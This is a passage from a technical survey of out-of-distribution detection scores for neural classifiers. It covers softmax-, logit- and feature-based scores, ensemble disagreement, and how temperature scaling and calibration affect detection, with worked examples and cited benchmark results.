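Large features can also make the MSP misleadingly high. The logits are a linear function of the features, so (ignoring the constant terms) multiplying the features by ten multiplies the logits by ten. If this changes the logits from (1, 0, 0) to (10, 0, 0), the MSP rises from 0.58 to 0.9999, although the features still point in the same direction.

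Entropy uses all the probabilities:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and $\log K$ when all $K$ classes share it evenly, and it ignores which classes are involved. With two classes, it ranks inputs exactly as maximum softmax probability (MSP) does. With more, it also depends on whether the remaining probability is concentrated on one other class or spread over many, so it should help when the probability is spread more widely for OOD inputs than for in-distribution inputs with the same MSP.

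Generalised entropy (GEN) gives much more weight to small probabilities:

$$G(p) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k^{\gamma} (1 - p_k)^{\gamma}, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1$$

With $\gamma = 0.1$, a class with probability 0.6 contributes 0.87 to the sum, and a class with probability 0.01 still contributes 0.63. The table compares two predictions over eleven classes.

| Probabilities | MSP | Entropy | GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
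| 0.6, 0.4 and nine zeros | 0.60 | 0.67 | 1.73 |
| 0.9 and ten times 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 7.09 |

The first prediction is more OOD-like under MSP and entropy, while the second is more OOD-like under GEN. GEN should therefore work when the network confuses at most two classes on ID inputs but assigns small probabilities to many classes on OOD inputs. However, it also adds up small probabilities that are uninformative. Nine hundred classes with a probability of one in a million each would contribute 226 to the sum, so implementations usually include only the largest probabilities.

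All three scores are less reliable when many classes are similar. ImageNet, for example, has more than a hundred classes of dog. Suppose a network spreads its probability evenly over a hundred of them for a blurry photograph of a dog, but splits it evenly between two classes for an OOD image. The dog photograph has an MSP of 0.01, an entropy of 4.6 and a GEN of 63, while the OOD image has 0.5, 0.69 and 1.7. All three scores rank the dog photograph as more OOD-like, although the network has only failed to identify the breed.

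### The level of the logits

Adding the same constant $c$ to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the constant cancels:

$$\frac{e^{z_k + c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + c}} = \frac{e^c\, e^{z_k}}{e^c \sum_j e^{z_j}} = p_k$$

Softmax thus removes the common level of the logits and keeps only the differences between them. Two popular scores retain the level. One is the maximum logit with its sign reversed, and the other is the energy:

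$$s_{\text{max logit}} = -\max_k z_k, \qquad s_{\text{energy}} = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

For both, lower logits mean a more OOD-like input. The next table shows the results of all five formulas for the logit vectors (4, 0, 0) and (10, 7, 7). The maximum logit and log-sum-exp values are given before the change of sign.

| Quantity | (4, 0, 0) | (10, 7, 7) | More OOD-like |
|---|---|---|---|
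| MSP | 0.965 | 0.909 | (10, 7, 7) |
| Entropy | 0.18 | 0.37 | (10, 7, 7) |
| GEN, $\gamma = 0.1$ | 2.05 | 2.24 | (10, 7, 7) |
| Maximum logit | 4 | 10 | (4, 0, 0) |
| Log-sum-exp | 4.04 | 10.09 | (4, 0, 0) |

The top class leads by 4 in the first vector and by 3 in the second. Softmax gives (10, 7, 7) the same probabilities as (3, 0, 0), so MSP ranks the second input as more suspicious. Energy ranks the first as more suspicious because its logits are lower overall. Which ranking is correct depends on why the overall logit level varies. Energy is right if familiar images usually produce a top logit near 10, because a top logit of only 4 then means weak support for every class. MSP is right if the level varies for reasons unrelated to familiarity, such as contrast.

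Energy and maximum logit usually rank inputs similarly, but they treat competition between classes differently. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula for the predicted class gives

$$\log \sum_k e^{z_k} = \max_k z_k - \log \max_k p_k$$

At a fixed maximum logit, a less confident prediction has a higher log-sum-exp, so the energy score rates it as more in-distribution. For example, the log-sum-exp is 5.10 for the logits (4, 4, 4) but 4.04 for (4, 0, 0). Energy therefore fails on an OOD input that produces moderately high logits for many classes. Maximum logit scores the two vectors equally because it uses only the top class.

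### When the level carries information

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, depends only on the probability given to the correct class, so it does not require the logit level to track familiarity. Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector*, object on these grounds to reading energy as a log-likelihood. The reading would be correct if $e^{z_k}$ were proportional to the joint density of the input and class $k$, because summing over classes would then give the density of the input. But adding any function $c(x)$ to all the logits shifts the log-sum-exp by $c(x)$ without changing the probabilities or the loss, so classification data cannot determine which version gives the density.

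Other parts of training do influence the level. Cross-entropy's gradients for the $K$ class weight vectors always sum to zero, so ordinary gradient descent on this loss never changes the sum of those vectors. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, then shrinks the sum towards zero. After long training with both, the average logit $\bar z$ is nearly the same for every input. Averaging $\log p_k = z_k - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$ over the classes gives

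$$\log \sum_j e^{z_j} = \bar z - \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k$$

When $\bar z$ is constant, energy is a function of the probabilities, but it is much more sensitive than MSP to how small the smallest ones are. Lowering an unlikely class's probability from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-8}$ barely changes MSP, but it doubles that class's contribution to the average on the right. In such a network, energy measures how small the probabilities of the other classes are, so it should work if they are smaller for ID inputs than for OOD ones.

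Unfamiliar inputs can also have higher maximum logits than familiar ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) trained a small network on only 500 MNIST digits and tested it on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from fifty alphabets. Maximum logit had an AUROC of 0.056, so the Omniglot characters nearly always had higher maximum logits than the digits. The logits still contained the information needed to separate the two, because the distance from an input's logit vector to those of the training digits had an AUROC of 0.991 on the same network. With 5,000 training digits, maximum logit's AUROC on Omniglot rose to 0.592, which is still poor.

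Burapacheep and Li propose a way to give the level a definite meaning. They rescale every feature vector to length one, so that the features lie on a sphere, and model each class with a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which resembles a Gaussian on the surface of a sphere. If $\mu_k$ is the central direction of class $k$ and $\kappa$ measures how tightly the features concentrate around it, the class density is $C_\kappa\, e^{\kappa \mu_k^\top h}$, where $C_\kappa$ is a normalising constant. For equally common classes,

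$$\log p(h) = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\kappa \mu_k^\top h} + \log \frac{C_\kappa}{K}$$

The first term on the right is the log-sum-exp of the logits $\kappa \mu_k^\top h$ and the second is a constant, so energy ranks inputs in the same order as density. Fixing the sphere and the shared $\kappa$ rules out adding an arbitrary function to the logits.

On ImageNet with ResNet-50, a convolutional network, this approach had an average FPR95 of 15.3% on three far-OOD datasets, compared with 38.4% for the energy of a conventionally trained network. Both the training and the score differ, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the formula. The likelihood interpretation is also weakened because the training loss rewards only correct class probabilities, not features that follow the assumed densities. Even a correct density would be the best statistic only against OOD inputs spread uniformly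 over that sphere.

### Distances in feature space

ResNet-50 has 2,048 features and, on ImageNet, 1,000 logits, so at least 1,048 independent directions in its feature space have no effect on any logit. If an input's features are unusual only in those directions, scores computed directly from the features can detect it, but MSP, entropy, GEN, maximum logit and energy cannot, because they depend only on the logits.

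The Mahalanobis distance compares the features with the mean $\mu_c$ of each class, using a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how training features vary:

$$s_{\text{Maha}} = \min_c \sqrt{(h - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_c)}$$

The inverse covariance scales distance relative to the features' spread in each direction. If features have a standard deviation of 3 in one direction and 1 in another, a point three units from the nearest mean is at distance 1 if it lies along the first direction and 3 if it lies along the second. When each class forms a Gaussian cluster with shared covariance $\Sigma$, the log density of class $c$ is a constant minus half the squared distance, so the score ranks inputs by their density under the nearest class. The score uses only the class means and the shared covariance, and ignores any other differences in the clusters' shapes.

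Distance to the class mean can fail as a score when a class does not form a single cluster. Suppose the features of cars seen from the front and from the side form two separate groups. The class mean then lies between the groups, where there are no cars. An OOD input at that point would have a distance of zero, so it would score as more typical of the class than any real car.

*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes another failure, in which outlying training features distort the covariance. For example, suppose 99% of training features have a variance of 1 in some direction, and the other 1% lie 20 units from the mean, half on each side. The variance rises to about 5. An OOD input five units from the mean in that direction then has a Mahalanobis distance of about 2.2 instead of 5.

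Real outputs are not exactly Gaussian, although the departure may be small. Raina and Schmah tested the correct-class logits of a Bayesian network trained on MNIST and rejected normality for all ten digits. With 5,000 values per test, however, even slight departures lead to rejection. The Shapiro–Wilk statistic, which equals 1 for a perfect fit, was between 0.983 and 0.998. The tests used logits, whereas Mahalanobis detectors normally use features.

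Guo and colleagues rescale the features to length one and adjust the covariance separately for each input. Together, these changes raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance on an ImageNet ResNet-50 from 0.684 to 0.874. Their ablation suggests that rescaling accounts for much of the gain, since rescaling alone reached 0.825. On a ViT, a transformer network for images, rescaling alone slightly lowered AUROC, from 0.943 to 0.925. Feature length seems to hurt detection in some networks and help it in others.

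Training a network to cluster features more tightly around their class means does not necessarily improve OOD detection. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, added a training penalty called CenterLoss that does this, and the average AUROC of a Mahalanobis-based detector fell from 0.948 to 0.937. Ray argues that the tighter clusters compress the margins between classes and distort the covariance. The result is weak evidence for a general rule, because the difference is small and the detector's last stage was trained on house-number images from the same collection as one of its three OOD test sets.

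### Nearest neighbours

The nearest-neighbour score assumes no cluster shape at all. It is the distance from the input's features to the $k$-th closest training example, whose features we can write as $h_{(k)}$:

$$s_{\text{kNN}} = \lVert h - h_{(k)} \rVert$$

In $d$ dimensions, a standard density estimate is proportional to $k / (n\, s_{\text{kNN}}^{\,d})$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, so a larger distance means a lower estimated density. The score should work when ID inputs are close to training examples and OOD inputs are in empty regions, including gaps like the one between the two groups of cars.

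The plain nearest-neighbour distance score fails when the classes have very different spreads. If members of one class typically lie 0.1 apart and members of another lie 1 apart, an OOD input 0.5 from the tight class is far outside it relative to its spread, but still scores as more familiar than an ordinary member of the loose class. The score also ignores the neighbours' labels, so it does not distinguish an input deep inside one class from an input where several classes meet.

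Raina and Schmah put the labels back. Let $d_c$ be the distance to the $k$-th nearest training example of class $c$, and let $c^*$ be the class for which it is smallest. Their score is

$$s_{\text{kNN}} + d_{c^*} - \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{c \neq c^*} d_c$$

The last two terms are strongly negative when an input is close to one class and far from all the others. With distances between logits on a network fine-tuned with 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, this addition raised the average AUROC over four OOD datasets from 0.818 to 0.903, about the same as maximum logit (0.907).

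The detector must also store and search the training features. Burapacheep and Li timed a search through 1.2 million ImageNet examples at 336 microseconds per input, not counting the network's own computation. Searching only 1% of the examples reduced this to 3.6 microseconds. The log-sum-exp score took 0.27 microseconds.

### Five scores on the same networks

Guo and colleagues compared many scores on networks with fixed weights, so only the score changes within each column of the table below. All four networks classify ImageNet photographs. ResNet-50 is convolutional, and ViT, Swin and DeiT are transformers. Each cell gives AUROC and FPR95, averaged over six OOD datasets.

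| Score | ViT | ResNet-50 | Swin | DeiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.889 / 43.5% | 0.740 / 71.0% | 0.813 / 63.5% | 0.798 / 67.0% |
| Maximum logit | 0.937 / 29.7% | 0.794 / 65.8% | 0.809 / 59.6% | 0.764 / 66.4% |
| Energy | 0.941 / 27.6% | 0.795 / 65.8% | 0.801 / 60.4% | 0.717 / 72.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.943 / 27.1% | 0.684 / 80.6% | 0.879 / 52.1% | 0.840 / 73.9% |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.926 / 34.4% | 0.844 / 57.5% | 0.851 / 65.2% | 0.828 / 76.2% |

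The choice of score matters a great deal, and the best score depends on the network. Mahalanobis has the highest AUROC on all three transformers but the lowest on ResNet-50, where nearest neighbours lead by 16 points. Energy beats MSP by five or six points on ViT and ResNet-50 but trails it by eight on DeiT. This may be because DeiT is trained with blended images and softened labels. Both discourage very large logits on familiar inputs, which may remove the difference in logit level between familiar and unfamiliar inputs that energy relies on.

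DeiT also shows how much the choice of metric matters. Mahalanobis and nearest neighbours have the highest AUROCs on it, yet they miss more OOD inputs at a 5% false alarm rate than any of the other scores. Someone choosing by AUROC would pick Mahalanobis, and someone who needs few false alarms would pick maximum logit. (Which scores lead across whole benchmarks is a separate matter.)

Which score does better can also depend on the kind of OOD input. In Burapacheep and Li's experiments with a conventionally trained ResNet-50, energy had a lower average FPR95 than MSP on three far-OOD datasets (38.4% against 51.5%). On NINCO, a near-OOD collection of photographs from classes outside ImageNet, energy had the higher FPR95 (60.6% against 56.9%), and the AUROCs were almost equal. A plausible explanation is that near-OOD inputs share many features with the known classes and so produce logits about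 as large as ID inputs do. Energy, which measures the overall level of the logits, would then separate the two poorly, while MSP would still be lower for some near-OOD inputs because several classes have similar logits.

### Scores from several networks

Some methods use many predictions for each input. An ensemble consists of several networks trained from different random starting points. A Bayesian neural network replaces each fixed weight with a probability distribution, the posterior, and drawing weights from it produces as many slightly different networks as one wants. Let $p^{(1)}, \dots, p^{(M)}$ be the class probabilities from $M$ such networks and $\bar p$ their average. Then

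$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{predictive entropy}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} H\big(p^{(m)}\big)}_{\text{expected entropy}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

Predictive entropy measures total uncertainty. Expected entropy is the average uncertainty of the individual networks, and mutual information is what remains, namely their disagreement. It also equals the information about the network's weights that one would expect to gain from learning the input's true label. Two networks and two classes are enough to show the difference:

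| Predictions of the two networks | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99) | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.64 |

The average prediction is the same in both rows. In the first, every network spreads its probability across classes, while in the second each network puts most of its probability on one class, but the class differs between networks. Other scores measure this disagreement more directly. Ray computed the variance of each class probability across an ensemble of five networks and added up the variances.

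The argument for mutual information is that networks should disagree on OOD inputs, where the training data do not determine their outputs, but should all be uncertain in the same way on an ambiguous ID input. *Logit Disagreement* (Raina, 2025) uses DirtyMNIST, a dataset in which half the digits are deliberately ambiguous, to illustrate the problem that mutual information is meant to solve. A single network's entropy separates these digits poorly from pictures of clothing, because a digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 also has high entropy.

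On standard datasets, mutual information has mostly lacked the expected advantage over predictive entropy. Raina trained Bayesian networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and tested each on four OOD datasets. Predictive entropy had the higher AUROC in seven of the eight cases and was practically tied with mutual information in the eighth. The table shows four of these cases, again with AUROC and FPR95. KMNIST consists of handwritten Japanese characters. The last column shows a score based on logits, which is explained below.

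| ID and OOD data | Mutual information | Predictive entropy | Logit disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clothing | 0.958 / 28.6% | 0.988 / 6.0% | 0.981 / 8.7% |
| MNIST, KMNIST | 0.973 / 15.0% | 0.973 / 15.6% | 0.978 / 11.7% |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 0.948 / 33.6% | 0.967 / 21.6% | 0.968 / 16.1% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.898 / 53.5% | 0.903 / 50.7% | 0.898 / 44.4% |

Raina and Schmah found a much larger gap between mutual information and predictive entropy with small training sets. On CIFAR-10 with 5,000 training images, the average AUROC over four OOD datasets was 0.687 for mutual information and 0.912 for predictive entropy. Even the entropy of a single ordinary network reached 0.905. On MNIST with 1,000 training images, the two Bayesian scores were close, at 0.904 and 0.918. Mutual information was clearly better in one case, a network trained on 500 digits and tested on KMNIST,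 with 0.861 against 0.753.

### Why disagreement underperforms

Raina suggests two reasons. Softmax probabilities are often overconfident, which would distort a score built from them. Mutual information also appears to have a long tail, with extreme values that hurt detection when the threshold allows few false alarms. The second reason fits the result for MNIST against clothing, where the AUROCs differ by 0.03 but FPR95 is almost five times as high for mutual information.

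The decomposition suggests another reason. Mutual information is predictive entropy minus expected entropy, so it helps only if expected entropy is mostly noise for OOD detection. On clean datasets with few ambiguous images, expected entropy is low for most ID inputs and often higher for OOD inputs, so subtracting it discards useful evidence. On data like DirtyMNIST, the subtraction should help because many ID inputs have high expected entropy. Results from curated benchmarks therefore don't show which score to use on data with many ambiguous inputs.

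Raina and Schmah attribute the collapse on CIFAR-10 to the prior, the distribution assumed for the weights before training. Their CIFAR-10 network had a simple Gaussian prior for each weight, while their MNIST network had a more flexible mixture of two Gaussians. But Raina's experiments used simple Gaussian priors on both datasets, and mutual information still reached AUROCs of at least 0.95 on MNIST and about 0.90 to 0.95 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, Raina also multiplied the standard deviations of the last layer's weights by 100 before sampling, to make the sampled networks differ more. The networks in the small-data study may have been too similar to give different predictions. The two studies also differ in architecture and training set size, so the cause of the collapse remains uncertain.

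Mutual information depends on how the networks come to differ. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, used it to distinguish the intensive-care records of newborns from the adult records on which their networks had trained. A single deterministic network gives every input a mutual information of zero, so its AUROC is 0.5. An ensemble of five reached 0.738, and a Bayesian network with an independent distribution for each weight reached 0.770. Their design, in which weights vary together because they share underlying factors, reached 0.802. SWAG, which approximates the posterior from the path the weights take during training, reached only 0.634. Some of these gaps are within the variation between training runs, but the range is wide for nominally the same statistic.

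### Disagreement between logits

Raina's alternative measures disagreement before softmax. Let $z^{(m)}$ be the logit that network $m$ gives to the class predicted by the average, with negative values replaced by a tiny positive number. The main version divides each logit by the sum over the networks and computes

$$D = \frac{1}{\sum_m \eta_m^2}, \qquad \eta_m = \frac{z^{(m)}}{\sum_j z^{(j)}}$$

$D$ equals $M$ when all the networks give the same logit and approaches 1 when one logit is much larger than the rest, so a low value suggests an OOD input. Two variants use the entropy of the $\eta_m$ and the standard deviation of $\log z^{(m)}$. In the table, $D$ generally did better than mutual information, especially in FPR95, and about as well as predictive entropy.

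Raina presents these scores as measures of disagreement, but they also depend on the logit level. Expanding the square gives

$$D = \frac{M}{1 + (\text{standard deviation} / \text{mean})^2}$$

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the $M$ logits. Four networks with logits 12, 10, 10 and 8 have $D = 3.92$. Lowering every logit by 6 leaves the absolute disagreement unchanged, but $D$ falls to 3.56 and the input looks more OOD-like. Part of the improvement over mutual information may therefore come from the same signal that maximum logit uses. The formula also explains why the three versions behave almost identically, with AUROCs that never differ by more than 0.002, since all of them measure the spread of the logits relative to their size.

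Raina and Schmah's results support this reading. They averaged the logits over 500 sampled networks and took the maximum, a score that does not explicitly measure disagreement. Its average AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.926, higher than that of either predictive entropy or mutual information. On MNIST with 1,000 training images, it was 0.935, compared with 0.504 for the maximum logit of a single conventionally trained network.

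## Probability calibration and its effect on detection

Calibration is the standard remedy for overconfidence, but it corrects it only on ID inputs. Its effect on detection is zero in some cases and unpredictable in others. It might be expected to help because MSP, entropy and GEN are functions of the class probabilities, which calibration makes more accurate, and because overconfidence is one explanation for why networks miss unfamiliar inputs.

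### Measuring and reducing miscalibration

ECE averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over bins of ID predictions. Suppose 60 of 100 predictions have a mean confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90, and the other 40 have a mean confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.60. The ECE is then $0.6 \times 0.05 + 0.4 \times 0.10 = 0.07$.

A network can have a low ECE even if its confidences are uninformative. For example, a network that is right on 90% of ID inputs and has a confidence of 0.9 on every input, ID or OOD, has an ECE of zero. Its MSP is useless for detection, with an AUROC of 0.5, because it is the same for all inputs.

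The usual way to reduce ECE after training is temperature scaling, which Chuan Guo, Geoff Pleiss and colleagues popularised in 2017. It divides all logits by one positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k(x; T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 evens out the probabilities. For the logits (4, 0, 0), MSP is 0.965 at $T = 1$, 0.787 at $T = 2$ and 0.576 at $T = 4$. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

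The standard procedure picks the $T$ that gives the true labels of held-out ID data the highest likelihood. Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood to zero yields a simple condition on those data, with $y_i$ the true class of input $x_i$:

$$\sum_i z_{y_i}(x_i) = \sum_i \sum_k p_k(x_i; T)\, z_k(x_i)$$

At the temperature $T$ that minimizes negative log-likelihood, the logit of the true class equals, on average, the mean logit under the network's temperature-scaled probabilities. For example, suppose a two-class network always gives in-distribution inputs a logit of 2 for the predicted class and 0 for the other, and is right 75% of the time. At $T = 1$ its confidence is 0.881, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.131. The condition holds at $T = 1.82$, where the confidence is 0.75 and the ECE is zero.

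For an OOD input with logits 6 and 0, scaling lowers this network's confidence from 0.998 to 0.964. Its confidence on this input is higher than on any ID input both before and after scaling.

### Confidence outside the ID data

Both ECE and the condition for $T$ depend only on ID inputs, so two networks can have the same ECE and behave in opposite ways on OOD data.

Suppose two ten-class networks, A and B, give identical outputs on all ID inputs. On half of these inputs their confidence is 0.95 and they are right 95% of the time. On the rest their confidence is 0.75 and they are right 75% of the time. Both therefore have an ECE of zero on ID data. On OOD inputs, network A spreads its probability evenly, so its MSP is 0.1, while network B has an MSP of 0.99. The AUROC of MSP is 1 for A and 0 for B. Temperature scaling fitted on ID data also gives the same $T$ for both networks.

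The construction also works when ID and OOD inputs partly overlap. If a region contains a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the ID inputs, arbitrary changes to the confidences there change ECE by at most $2\varepsilon$, because removing those inputs from their old bins changes ECE by at most $\varepsilon$, and so does adding them to new ones. For example, if only 0.5% of ID inputs fall where most OOD inputs occur, setting the network's confidences there to any values changes ECE by at most one percentage point.

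Ordinary networks can behave like network B. *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Cinà, 2024) builds on a theorem about networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network is linear within each of many regions. If one input variable is multiplied by a growing factor $\alpha$, the input eventually stays in a single region, where the differences between logits generally grow in proportion to $\alpha$, so the confidence approaches 1. Dividing the logits by a finite temperature $T$ does not prevent this, because an input roughly $T$ times as extreme produces the same confidence as before.

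### Two classes

With two classes, temperature cannot change the AUROC of MSP at all. Let $d = |z_1 - z_2|$ be the gap between the two logits. Then

$$\max_k p_k(x; T) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/T}}$$

For every positive $T$, MSP is a strictly increasing function of $d$, so it always ranks inputs by $d$. Changing $T$ therefore doesn't affect AUROC or the power at any given false alarm rate. The same holds for entropy, because with two classes it is a decreasing function of MSP.

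The results of Azizmalayeri and colleagues agree with the proof. They trained networks on eICU, a collection of intensive-care records, to predict whether a patient would die in hospital, and created OOD records by multiplying one variable by 10, 100 or 1,000. For a residual network, the AUROC of MSP fell from 0.479 to 0.306 and then 0.132 as the multiplier increased. Temperature scaling reduced the network's ECE from 1.81% to 1.17% but left all three AUROCs unchanged to the last printed digit. The AUROCs were also unchanged for a transformer and for a second two-class task, detecting eye disease in diabetics.

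When Azizmalayeri and colleagues added a term to MSP that grows with unusually large activations in the network's last hidden layer, the lowest of the three AUROCs rose from 0.132 to 0.936 on the same inputs. They designed the term for this failure, so the size of the gain doesn't indicate how much the term helps on other kinds of OOD data. On photographs from other datasets, the term raised a CIFAR-10 network's AUROC only from 0.884 to 0.887.

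### Three classes or more

With a third class, MSP depends on more than one gap, and temperature changes how much each gap affects it. The next table compares two inputs, with logits (10, 8, 0) and (10, 7, 7). The last two columns give the AUROC of MSP when all ID inputs have one of these logit vectors and all OOD inputs have the other.

| Temperature | MSP of (10, 8, 0) | MSP of (10, 7, 7) | AUROC if (10, 8, 0) is ID | AUROC if (10, 7, 7) is ID |
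|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.909 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.457 | 0.403 | 1 | 0 |

The order flips at $T \approx 1.45$, well within the range that calibration might choose. Writing MSP in terms of the gaps explains why:

$$\max_k p_k(x; T) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k \neq \hat y} e^{-(z_{\hat y} - z_k)/T}}$$

Here $\hat y$ is the predicted class. At low temperatures, the largest term dominates the sum, and it comes from the class with the next-highest logit. The gap to that class is 2 in the first vector and 3 in the second, so the second vector has higher confidence. At high temperatures, all the gaps count about equally, and their average is 6 in the first vector and 3 in the second, so the first has higher confidence.

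Suppose now that (10, 8, 0) is the ID vector and that the true classes occur exactly as often as the probabilities at $T = 1$ imply. Calibration is then perfect at $T = 1$, but the AUROC is 0. At $T = 10$, the ECE is 0.42 and the AUROC is 1. If the ID and OOD vectors are swapped, the calibrated temperature separates them perfectly. It is impossible to tell from labelled ID data which case applies.

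### ODIN and the limit of high temperature

The ODIN detector chooses its temperature for detection, with no regard for calibration. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* explains why a high temperature can help by expanding the softmax for large $T$. With $K$ classes, let $U_1$ be the mean gap between the top logit and the others, and $U_2$ the mean squared gap:

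$$U_1 = \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{k \neq \hat y} (z_{\hat y} - z_k), \qquad U_2 = \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{k \neq \hat y} (z_{\hat y} - z_k)^2$$

Replacing each exponential by the first three terms of its Taylor series gives

$$\max_k p_k(x; T) \approx \frac{1}{K - \dfrac{K-1}{T}\left(U_1 - \dfrac{U_2}{2T}\right)}$$

so that MSP ranks inputs approximately by $U_1 - U_2/(2T)$. In the three-class example at $T = 10$, this quantity is $6 - 2.6 = 3.4$ for (10, 8, 0) and $3 - 0.45 = 2.55$ for (10, 7, 7), in agreement with the exact order. As $T$ increases further, the second term vanishes and only the mean gap remains.

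Whether this is an improvement depends on the data. For a DenseNet, a type of convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10, the mean gap was usually larger on ID images than on OOD images. Among images with the same mean gap, ID images also had a larger $U_2$, which counts against them. For instance, a dog photograph had a high logit for dog, a fairly high one for cat and much lower ones for vehicles, as in the pattern (10, 8, 0), whereas an OOD image had one high logit and nine similar low ones, as in (10, 7, 7). A high temperature removes the penalty that the dog photograph would otherwise receive for its fairly high cat logit.

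The mean gap equals $\frac{K}{K-1}(\max_k z_k - \bar z)$, where $\bar z$ is the average logit. When long training with weight decay has made $\bar z$ nearly constant, MSP at a very high temperature ranks inputs almost exactly as the maximum logit does. That fits the observation that raising ODIN's temperature beyond about 100 made little further difference.

The detector also moves every pixel by a small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases MSP before it computes the score. To first order, this raises the logarithm of MSP by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of its gradient. ID images tended to have larger gradients than OOD images with the same MSP, so their scores rose more.

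Temperature scaling and input perturbation together cut FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% on a DenseNet with CIFAR-10 as ID data and cropped images from TinyImageNet as OOD data. On a harder task, with 80 of the classes in CIFAR-100 as ID data and the other 20 as OOD data, FPR95 fell only from 84.1% to 81.1%. The main experiments used the temperature and $\epsilon$ that minimised FPR95 on 1,000 held-out images from each OOD dataset. Such images are rarely available in deployment, although the paper reports that the choice of tuning images appeared to matter little.

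ODIN's temperature in the CIFAR-10 experiment was 1,000, which leaves the network very poorly calibrated. Unless the logits are in the hundreds, dividing them by 1,000 gives all ten classes a probability close to 0.1. The network classified 95% of the test images correctly, so its ECE at that temperature would be about 0.85.

A system can avoid the conflict by using two temperatures. *VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026) describes a classifier that compares an image's features with one learned direction per class. It computes class probabilities at a temperature fitted to labelled ID data, and its OOD score at a separate, fixed temperature of 0.1. The final calibration step therefore does not affect the OOD score.

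### What temperature scaling did in experiments

The cleanest test of whether calibration helps detection changes only the temperature and keeps the network and score formula fixed. Azizmalayeri and colleagues ran this test on images, in addition to their two-class tasks. The table shows the ECE and the AUROC of MSP for a ResNet-32 before and after temperature scaling. "Scaled inputs" are ID images with one input variable multiplied by 10, and "adversarial" images are ID images altered to maximise the network's loss. "Other datasets" is an average over several collections of real images.

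| ID data | ECE | Scaled inputs | Adversarial | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.38% → 0.31% | 0.525 → 0.534 | 0.597 → 0.060 | 0.983 → 0.948 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.47% → 1.28% | 0.880 → 0.931 | 0.002 → 0.000 | 0.884 → 0.883 |
| CIFAR-100 | 13.33% → 4.39% | 0.290 → 0.341 | 0.020 → 0.017 | 0.750 → 0.755 |

Azizmalayeri and colleagues say that calibration improved detection by at most 1% across all their experiments. Their two-class results fit that summary, but their image results include gains of about five points and losses of up to 54. On the other datasets, which are the most realistic test, the changes were −3.5, −0.1 and +0.5 points for ResNet-32 and +2.8, +0.9 and −1.2 points for fully connected networks, an average of about −0.1 across the six.

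The size of the calibration gain did not predict the effect on detection. CIFAR-100 had by far the largest reduction in ECE, but its AUROC on other datasets rose by only half a point. MNIST had almost no miscalibration to remove, but detection got worse in two of the three tests.

The drop on adversarial MNIST images, from 0.597 to 0.060, is probably due to rounding. In single-precision arithmetic, a softmax probability rounds to exactly 1 when the other classes' probabilities sum to less than about 1 in 33 million. A very confident network can therefore produce many ties between ID and OOD inputs, and each tie counts as one half in the AUROC. A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities far enough from 1 for the computer to distinguish them, which breaks the ties. Here, breaking the ties would have lowered the AUROC because the altered images had the larger logits, and maximum logit had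 an AUROC of only 0.027 on them. Rounding can also create small exceptions to the two-class proof, which assumes exact arithmetic.

### Training for better calibration

Training methods can do more than temperature scaling because they change the features and logits themselves. One family adds a penalty for miscalibration to the training loss. ECE is awkward for this purpose because its bins make it jump as confidences change, so *Foundations of Reliable Inference* uses a smooth substitute:

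$$\mathcal{E} = \left( \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} (c_i - r_i)(c_j - r_j)\, \kappa(r_i, r_j) \right)^{1/2}$$

Here $r_i$ is the confidence on training example $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. The kernel $\kappa$ gives more weight to pairs with similar confidences. If the network is overconfident on a group of examples with similar confidences, most of the products are positive and the penalty is large. The penalty is small if errors in both directions cancel, as they should at a calibrated confidence level.

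Like ECE, the penalty doesn't use OOD inputs, and in the CIFAR-100 experiment mentioned at the start it improved calibration without helping detection. The thesis describes the two goals as often conflicting. The definition of calibration doesn't require a conflict, since network A above has perfect calibration and perfect detection. A plausible mechanism is that a penalty on overconfidence lowers confidence on ID inputs but leaves confidence on OOD inputs roughly unchanged, so the two distributions overlap more.

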